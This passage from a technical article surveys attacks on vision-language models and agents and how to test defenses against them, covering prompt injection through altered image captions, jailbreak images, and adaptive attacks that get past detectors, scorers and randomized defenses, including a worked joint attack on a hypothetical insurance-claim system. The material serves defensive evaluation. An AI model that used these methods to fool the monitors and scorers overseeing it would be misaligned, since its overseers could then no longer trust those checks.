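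The researchers used the graphs to study two additions to the agent. In the reflection agent, an evaluator reviews each attempt. If it rejects the first one, it writes a comment and the agent tries once more. In the tree-search agent, the model proposes up to three actions at each step and a scoring model (the value function) picks one. Each component received either a clean caption or one from the attacked captioner. The table shows the attack success rates. The rate for the agent without either addition was 31 percent.

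| Agent | Only the acting model attacked | Both attacked | Only the evaluator or value function attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reflection | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| With tree search | 26% | 38% | 8% |

The first attempt achieved the attacker's goal in 31 percent of tasks, but an evaluator with a clean caption accepted such attempts in 18 percent of tasks. Second attempts achieved the goal in another 7 percent, for a total of 25 percent. With an attacked caption, the evaluator accepted harmful first attempts in 21 percent of tasks. It also rejected more harmless attempts, and some of its comments included instructions to pursue the attacker's goal.

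In the last column, the acting model saw only clean captions, but corrupting the evaluator or value function still hijacked the agent in 8 percent of tasks. Wu and colleagues write of tree search that "the more the agent explores, the more it can be exploited".

The differences are modest. On 200 tasks, the increases from 31 to 36 and 38 percent amount to 10 and 14 tasks, and either could partly be chance. It is more convincing that both agents had a lower rate when the added component was clean and a higher rate when it wasn't.

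By the same calculation as for best-of-eight, with three independent proposals that are each bad 31 percent of the time, a perfectly accurate scorer would pick a bad one 3 percent of the time and a fully corrupted scorer would do so 67 percent of the time. The actual rates were 26 and 38 percent. The value function was evidently neither very accurate with clean captions nor fully under the attacker's control with altered ones, and the proposals were probably far from independent.

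### Prompts, paraphrases and a second look

Wu and colleagues also tried four defenses on the agent with the attacked captioner, two of which were safety prompts. One told GPT-4o to trust the screenshot over the text if they disagreed and to ignore hostile instructions. The other told it to stop immediately if it noticed either problem. Neither made the agent more robust, even though the attack reached GPT-4o as readable text, where prompts usually work best.

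The third defense, which had GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text before using it, lowered the attack success rate from 31 to 27.5 percent. Paraphrasing can disrupt unusual wording, but it preserves a false claim about a product.

The fourth defense, a consistency check, brought the rate close to zero. The agent had GPT-4o caption each image on the page separately, then used the caption in place of any text that disagreed with it. Since 70 percent of the pages had more than ten images, this required many more calls to the model.

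The attack in that test targeted only the small captioner, and the check replaced the captioner's output. An attacker who knew about the check would target GPT-4o's captions instead. Wu and colleagues had already done this in another experiment with images computed on public CLIP models, and 38 percent of GPT-4o's captions carried the attacker's goal. The attack succeeded 19 percent of the time against an agent that relied on those captions. They give 38 percent as the upper limit for the consistency check under this attack, though a stronger transfer attack could raise it. The check still gives some protection because the attacker has to fool a closed model.

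### Searching for a safe answer

Some defenses for vision-language models use search to avoid harmful answers. *ETA* (Ding, Li and Zhang, 2024) first runs two checks. CLIP measures how closely the image matches a list of unsafe topics, and a reward model, a language model trained to rate answers, scores the first reply. If both checks flag a problem, the system starts a new reply with a phrase such as "As an AI assistant," and builds it one sentence at a time. It draws five candidates for each sentence and keeps the one that scores best for safety and relevance to the image.

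They tested this with an attack image from earlier work by Qi and colleagues and a written instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase. Unsafe replies fell from 97.5 to 22.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and from 100 to 12.5 percent for the 13-billion-parameter version.

It isn't clear how much these results depend on the image. In a separate text-only test, the same written instruction made the smaller LLaVA give unsafe replies to 98.9 percent of harmful requests, and the search reduced that to 2.3 percent. The search seems very good at countering the written instruction, but we can't tell from the combined test how well it counters optimized pixels.

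Nobody had optimized the image against the two checks either. Both use fixed thresholds, which block PGD as any other discrete choice does. But CLIP's score has a smooth gradient, and because the search starts only when both checks raise a flag, an attacker can prevent the search by defeating just one. Requiring only one flag reduced unsafe replies on a harmful-request test from 17.0 to 11.7 percent. Ding and colleagues still required both, because the one-flag rule raised the false-alarm rate from 0.3 to 6.0 percent and lowered accuracy on questions about text in pictures by three points.

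Immune, a reward-guided defense from 2025, applies a safety score to every token. As *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* describes it, the score for a candidate token y is

log π(y | s) + λ · R(s, y).

Here π is the model's own probability, R is the safety reward, λ sets how much the reward counts, and s contains the image, the question and the reply so far. If the attacker's pixels left R unchanged, R would act like the fixed shift in the earlier toy example, which a large enough change in the first term can overcome. A developer can make that harder by increasing λ, but this also leads to more refusals. But s includes the image, so any reward model that uses the image is open to the same kind of attack as the model it supervises.

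A check can also fail because it tests for the wrong thing. ECSO asks the model whether its own reply is harmful and, if so, has it answer again from a written description of the image. *AVERT* tested ECSO in November 2026 on images that plant instructions or false answers. With ECSO in place, the average success rate across four attacks was still between 72.6 and 90.0 percent. For a perturbation attack at 16/255 on one Qwen model, the rate ranged from 10.0 to 98.2 percent depending on the attacker's goal. Most of the planted replies weren't harmful in the sense that ECSO checks for, so it passed them on unchanged.

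## How to test such a defense against an attacker who knows it

A defense can stop every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against somebody who designs a new attack around it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups used such attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

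All 12 defenses deal with text attacks, and three of them consist of extra prompting. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for example with special delimiters, so the model can recognize it and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. RPO adds a prompt that an optimizer tuned against known jailbreaks.

The researchers tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office and travel tasks while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. When a language model repeatedly rewrote the planted text based on earlier attempts, the attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against RPO, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98 percent of the time and a gradient attack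 96 percent.

Those figures vary by model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 100 percent of the time with no defense, 99 percent with Spotlighting and 95 percent with Prompt Sandwiching. On GPT-5 Mini, the rates were 75, 47 and 69 percent. The paper concludes that prompting made the models no more robust, but Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini may be an exception. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. They expected repeated runs to succeed against GPT-5 Mini too.

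They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. People and the automated search both attacked 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent, but this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

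The paper draws four lessons:

1. Small fixed test sets mislead, because a defense can fit the known attacks without stopping new ones.
2. Automated attacks can break a defense, but a defense that survives them may still be weak.
3. Human attackers still find weaknesses that automated attacks miss.
4. Models that grade replies make mistakes, and an optimized attack can exploit those mistakes.

Most of this applies directly to images, but people and programs have different strengths there. The paper calls gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommends methods that work on the wording directly. For images, it notes that PGD and similar algorithms, which need little compute, broke defenses far more effectively than any person could. An image test without gradients therefore leaves out the strongest attack available. People are still good at writing readable instructions into pictures, but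 they can't choose 338,688 pixel values by hand. In attacks that use optimized noise, their main job is to understand the defense and give the optimizer the right objective.

### One system, attacked part by part

Suppose an insurer uses a vision-language model to sort photographs of damaged cars. The model answers "approve" to pay a small claim at once, or "refer" to send it to a member of staff. The developer has added a defense that combines three familiar ideas:

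- A safety prompt tells the model to judge only the visible damage and to disregard anything suspicious in the image.
- The system makes five copies of the photograph, adds fresh random noise to each, and takes a majority vote over the results.
- For each copy, the model writes eight answers, and a scorer that also sees the photograph picks the best one.

The developer tries 100 attack images left over from tests of the undefended model. None of them gets an "approve".

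A proper test starts with a written statement of the attacker's goal, access and budget. A tester who chooses these after seeing the results can usually find some under which the defense looks good. Here the attacker wants the system to approve photographs that it would refer if they were unaltered. The attacker has the model's and scorer's weights, the prompt and the noise strength, but can't predict the random numbers used for a particular claim. Croce and colleagues set the same limit when they attacked randomized defenses. The perturbation budget is 8/255, because staff sometimes look at the photographs. The statement also fixes how many times a claimant may submit the same photograph.

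The tester then runs the attack on the undefended model. If PGD at 8/255 makes that model approve only 40 percent of the photographs, the tester needs to strengthen the attack before using it to evaluate the defense.

Next, the tester attacks each part of the defense separately. The tester runs PGD with the safety prompt included when that prompt is the only defense, and uses EOT when the noisy copies are the only defense. The scorer needs its own attack, which makes it rate "approve" above "refer". These separate tests show which parts of the defense help, but not how the complete system behaves.

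To attack everything together, the tester needs one objective that covers all the parts. Let p be the probability that a single answer is "approve". Let w be 1 if the scorer prefers "approve" for that copy and 0 if it prefers "refer". The chosen answer is then "approve" with probability

r = w · [1 − (1 − p)⁸] + (1 − w) · p⁸.

If the scorer prefers "approve", one such answer among the eight is enough. If it prefers "refer", all eight answers have to be "approve".

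The scorer's preference w jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful slope. As in BPDA, the tester replaces it with a smooth curve that rises as the score for "approve" overtakes the score for "refer". A backward pass can then compute how each pixel affects r through both the model and the scorer. The tester averages log r over many noisy copies and runs PGD on the average. The tester uses the smooth curve only to compute the attack, and counts successes by submitting the finished image to the real system, with fresh noise and the real vote.

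Some invented numbers show why the joint attack matters. The last column assumes that all five copies behave alike.

| What the attack changes | Single answers that are "approve" | Scorer prefers | One copy votes "approve" | System approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 60% | Refer | 1.7% | 0.005% |
| Only the scorer | 2% | Approve | 14.9% | 2.6% |
| Both | 30% | Approve | 94.2% | 99.8% |

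A tester who attacked only the model would conclude that the system approves a bad claim about once in 22,000 tries. Attacking only the scorer would also make the system look safe. Attacking both together almost always succeeds, even though the joint attack influences the model's answers half as much as the attack on the model alone.

The tester should also run attacks that need no gradient through the defended system, such as a transfer attack built on the undefended model and a query-only attack that changes the input, checks the vote and keeps the changes that help. Both use less information than the gradient attack, so they should do no better. If either succeeds more often, the tester has probably made a mistake in computing the gradients, or the defense is masking them.

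### Checking the attack

Suppose the best attack on the insurer's system succeeds on only 5 percent of photographs. That could mean that few images within the budget fool the system, or that many do and the attack failed to find them.

One way to check the attack is to raise ε until every pixel can be changed to any value. The attacker could then replace the wrecked car with a picture of a lightly scratched one, which the system is supposed to approve. The attack's success rate must therefore approach 100 percent, and if it levels off at 40 percent, the attack is flawed. The success rate should also never fall as ε grows, because every image allowed under a smaller ε is still allowed under a larger one.

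The 100 percent requirement is too strict for jailbreaks, because a model might refuse a harmful written request whatever picture comes with it. The tester can still compare the defended and undefended models at an unlimited budget, and the rule that success must not fall applies as before.

The tester also increases the number of steps, restarts and random draws until the success rate stops rising. If an attack succeeds 5 percent of the time with 1,000 steps and 30 percent with 10,000, the final rate is still unknown. For randomized defenses, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) proposes a minimum of 50 draws. That is a reasonable starting point, but a very noisy defense may need many more.

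The tester should also repeat the attack with a fixed random seed, so that the noise is the same every time. Croce and colleagues did this for some defenses to find out whether the effect came from randomness or optimization. If the attack's success rate on the insurer's system rises from 5 to 90 percent with a fixed seed, the apparent security came from the unpredictable noise. The noise may offer real protection, or the attack may have averaged over too few draws. The tester can't claim that the defense works until an attack that averages over many more draws has the same low success rate.

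Sometimes the noise is predictable by accident. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot, 2026) describes a defense that made five noisy copies of each image, using the same five seeds every time. Images of the same size therefore received identical noise, which an attacker who had read the code could have computed exactly.

### Why a clean checklist is not proof

Several of these checks go back to warning signs that Athalye and colleagues saw in defenses with masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, list five:

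- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation fall short of 100 percent.
- Random sampling finds images that fool the model.
- A larger budget does not increase success.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but later papers treated a defense with none of these signs as free of gradient masking.

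Popovic and colleagues found a counterexample that had passed all five checks: Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. In one test, an adversarially trained image classifier without the noise kept 50.9 percent accuracy under PGD at 4/255. With noise in its weights, it appeared to keep 60.6 percent. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 draws, accuracy fell to 44.5 percent, so the noise had made the network less robust. The same reversal happened with all 16 noisy networks they tested. The attacks used only ten steps, so even the lower figures may be too high.

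The earlier calculation about random draws suggests why the checklist missed this. One noisy gradient gave the right sign for only 54 percent of the pixel values, but it still moved the model's answer in the attacker's favor. An attack like that is weak but otherwise looks normal, because it improves with more steps and a larger budget and beats random guessing. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but warn that this may not catch every case.

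A small sample can also miss an attack that sometimes works. If an attack succeeds at a rate s, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − s)ⁿ. With s at 3 percent and n at 100, that chance is just under 5 percent, so zero successes in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The upper limit on the rate after n trials without a success is roughly 3/n, so a tester needs about 300 such trials to rule out a rate of 1 percent, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1 percent.

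Even at a 3 percent success rate, an attacker with 20 independent submissions has a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also covers only the attack the tester ran. Testing 3,000 leftover images instead of the developer's 100 would still not measure how well the defense stops images optimized against the defended system.

### Counting successes

For the insurer, a scoring program that looks for the word "approve" in each reply would count "I can't approve this claim" as a success for the attacker. Requiring the whole answer to match avoids this error, but open-ended replies are harder to score.

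Nutfullin and colleagues found a much larger scoring error when they audited their own earlier experiments, which had tested simplified versions of AdaShield, RapGuard and SmoothVLM on eight vision-language models. A keyword list flagged 7,532 of 28,000 replies to harmless questions as refusals. Using labels from a language model judge, the researchers estimated that there were about 138 refusals, or 0.52 percent, which made the keyword count 54.6 times as high as the estimate.

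About 90 percent of the false refusals, meaning replies that the keyword scorer flagged but the judge considered answers, came from setups with one defensive prompt. That prompt told the model to check whether the request was "harmful, illegal, or unethical". Models often repeated those words to say that the request was fine, and then answered it. The scorer counted these answers as refusals because its keyword list included "harmful" and "unethical".

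This kind of error varies with the defense, so it doesn't cancel out when a researcher compares defenses. It can also make a defense look safer under attack than it is. The keyword scorer counted any reply with a refusal word as safe, even if the reply went on to comply. When the researchers added two defensive prompts, the keyword safety score rose in 27 of 32 comparisons, but the surviving data aren't enough to determine how much of that increase came from safer replies.

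A model judge is an imperfect replacement because it labels refusals inconsistently. When it labeled 580 replies twice, its two labels matched on 95.3 percent of them, but its agreement on which replies were refusals was only 18.2 percent. The estimate of 138 is therefore rough, but the judge would have had to miss thousands of refusals to account for the difference.

The audit also found faults in the attacks. One benchmark had images for only 360 of its 2,000 entries, and the program could continue with the text alone when an image was missing. Another test was supposed to use an optimized patch, but the code drew some text and a random rectangle instead. The scorer counted empty replies as safe. The researchers discarded the safety results from three of their seven benchmarks. To catch such faults, a tester can save exactly what the model received and returned, and read a sample of both.

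Attackers can also exploit a scorer. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacker model learned that repeating the target words many times made the defended model more likely to echo them, which earned a high score but revealed little about the defense. The researchers checked every attack by hand to make sure it hadn't merely exploited the scoring.

### FlowGuard

Two defenses from 2026 come with adaptive tests by their own developers, which is more than most of the field does. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlowGuard, a detector that looks for unusual interactions between image and text. It runs the model on the question alone, on the image with a neutral prompt, and on both together. It then computes four numbers from the probabilities of the first word in each case, such as how far the combined prediction departs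 from each separate one. A second program, trained on 10,000 harmless inputs, turns these numbers into an anomaly score, and the system blocks any input that scores above 0.5.

Against existing attacks on LLaVA-1.5, FlowGuard held the success rate to 14.2 percent or less. For the adaptive test, Yeon and colleagues had the attacker seek a harmful reply while also bringing the four numbers close to their average for harmless inputs. A weight λ set the importance of this second aim.

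| Weight λ | Attack success | Anomaly score | Chance that an attack looks more suspicious than a harmless input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 92% |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 78% |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 52% |

Yeon and colleagues conclude that an attacker can have stealth or success, "but not both at once". Their results show a tradeoff, and the attack clearly works when it ignores the detector, but the evidence for such a firm conclusion is limited.

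The attacker minimized the distance to the harmless average, which is harder than necessary. Passing the detector requires only a score below 0.5, and many harmless inputs are far from the average. The scoring program has no gradient, but a tester could train a smooth network to imitate it and attack that network, or search using the score alone. The four weights are also far apart, with no results between λ = 1 and λ = 10, where the score crosses the threshold.

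The table also reports success and suspicion separately, so a developer can't tell from these figures how many attempts both obtain a harmful reply and escape detection, which is what they need to know. At λ = 1, 42.1 percent of attempts succeeded and some evidently looked quite ordinary, but the number that did both is unknown.

In another test, Yeon and colleagues optimized a text suffix and an image separately to push the model toward the same opening words. FlowGuard cut the success rate of these pairs from 86.4 to 11.2 percent. Neither optimization took the detector into account, so the attack was strong but not adaptive.

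### Gradient Token Masking

In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that many attack images depend on a small share of their visual tokens. Their defense, Gradient Token Masking, measures how strongly each visual token affects the model's internal state just before the model writes its first word. It then replaces the most influential 5 percent with zeros, which for LLaVA-1.5 would be about 29 of 576 tokens.

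Zhang and colleagues first tested the defense on attacks that weren't designed to get past it. In their main test with jailbreak images, the success rate fell to 0.9 percent or less. It was between 1 and 6 percent for images made with two other optimizers, and between 10 and 25 percent for three jailbreaks that altered both the image and the text. Even a very low success rate on such attacks is weak evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who knows about it. For example, DiffPure cut the success rate to zero in the team's tests of other prompt-injection images, but Kassis and colleagues had already broken it as a defense for image classifiers.

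The adaptive tests are more informative. One attack added a penalty when the image's influence was concentrated in the tokens the defense would remove. Another applied the defense's masking at every step, so the image could only affect the model through the remaining tokens.

| Budget | No defense | Ordinary attack | Attack that spreads its influence | Attack with masking at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
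| 32/256 | 82.7% | 0.9% | 4.6% | 19.1% |
| 64/256 | 68.2% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 31.8% |

At the larger budget, knowing the defense raised the attacker's success rate from zero to almost a third. As far as these tests can show, the defense still stopped more than half of the attacks that worked without it.

The results for the undefended model give reason to doubt that the attacks were strong enough. Success fell from 82.7 to 68.2 percent when the budget doubled, which can't happen with an attack that finds the best permitted image. If the attack missed so many images that would have worked on the undefended model, it probably missed some on the defended one too. The adaptive attacks used 1,000 steps, so a natural next test would use more steps, combine the two methods and increase ε to the limit. Zhang and colleagues did test an unlimited budget, but with images made without taking the defense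 into account.

They also tried a smooth version of the masking step. The attacker's loss hardly fell in 10,000 steps, and they report unstable optimization. By the checks above, a loss that hardly falls suggests a faulty attack more than a strong defense.

### Realistic attackers, and what the defense costs

*The Attacker Moves Second* assumes a well-resourced attacker because it set out to test whether each defense works, not how much effort it takes to break. A developer might object that no real attacker has the weights, the source code and unlimited computing time. The paper accepts that a defense can rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but argues that a defense that falls to a cluster of GPUs in 24 hours does not offer that kind of security.

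The objection matters little for many of the 12 defenses. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically needed 13 attempts to find its first working injection when there was no defense, and 14 against either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. Keeping a defense secret also gave only modest protection. MELON looks for injections by running the agent a second time with a different task. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time, and one with full knowledge of it succeeded 95 percent.

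The objection is stronger when a defense makes attacks take much more work. A tester can account for this by publishing the attack success rate at several levels of effort and access. The insurer might learn, for example, that its system withstands 100 queries from an outsider but not an hour of white-box optimization. Whether that is good enough depends on who is likely to attack and whether the model's weights are public. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly concedes that filters, though limited, are useful because they block unsophisticated attacks.

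An evaluation should also report how a defense affects ordinary users, since a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, limited the search attack's success rate to 71 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest rate for that model. But the agent completed only 39 percent of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74 percent without it.

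FlowGuard flagged 2.4 percent of harmless inputs and took about 1.3 seconds per input. A stricter threshold reduced average attack success from 8.2 to 7.8 percent but flagged 9.8 percent of harmless inputs. Gradient Token Masking added 0.2 seconds to a 3.3-second reply. An appendix to its paper reports that scores fell from 62.3 to 56.8 on MM-Vet and from 67.6 to 61.8 percent on a test of small details in large pictures, although the paper describes the loss of ability on ordinary tasks as virtually nil.

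The insurer's defense would need much more computation, because the system would have to write and score 40 answers for every photograph instead of one. In the experiments by Nutfullin and colleagues, using just five noisy copies made processing take 5.5 to 12.8 times as long. The insurer would also have to count how many honest claims the system sends to staff because of the added noise.
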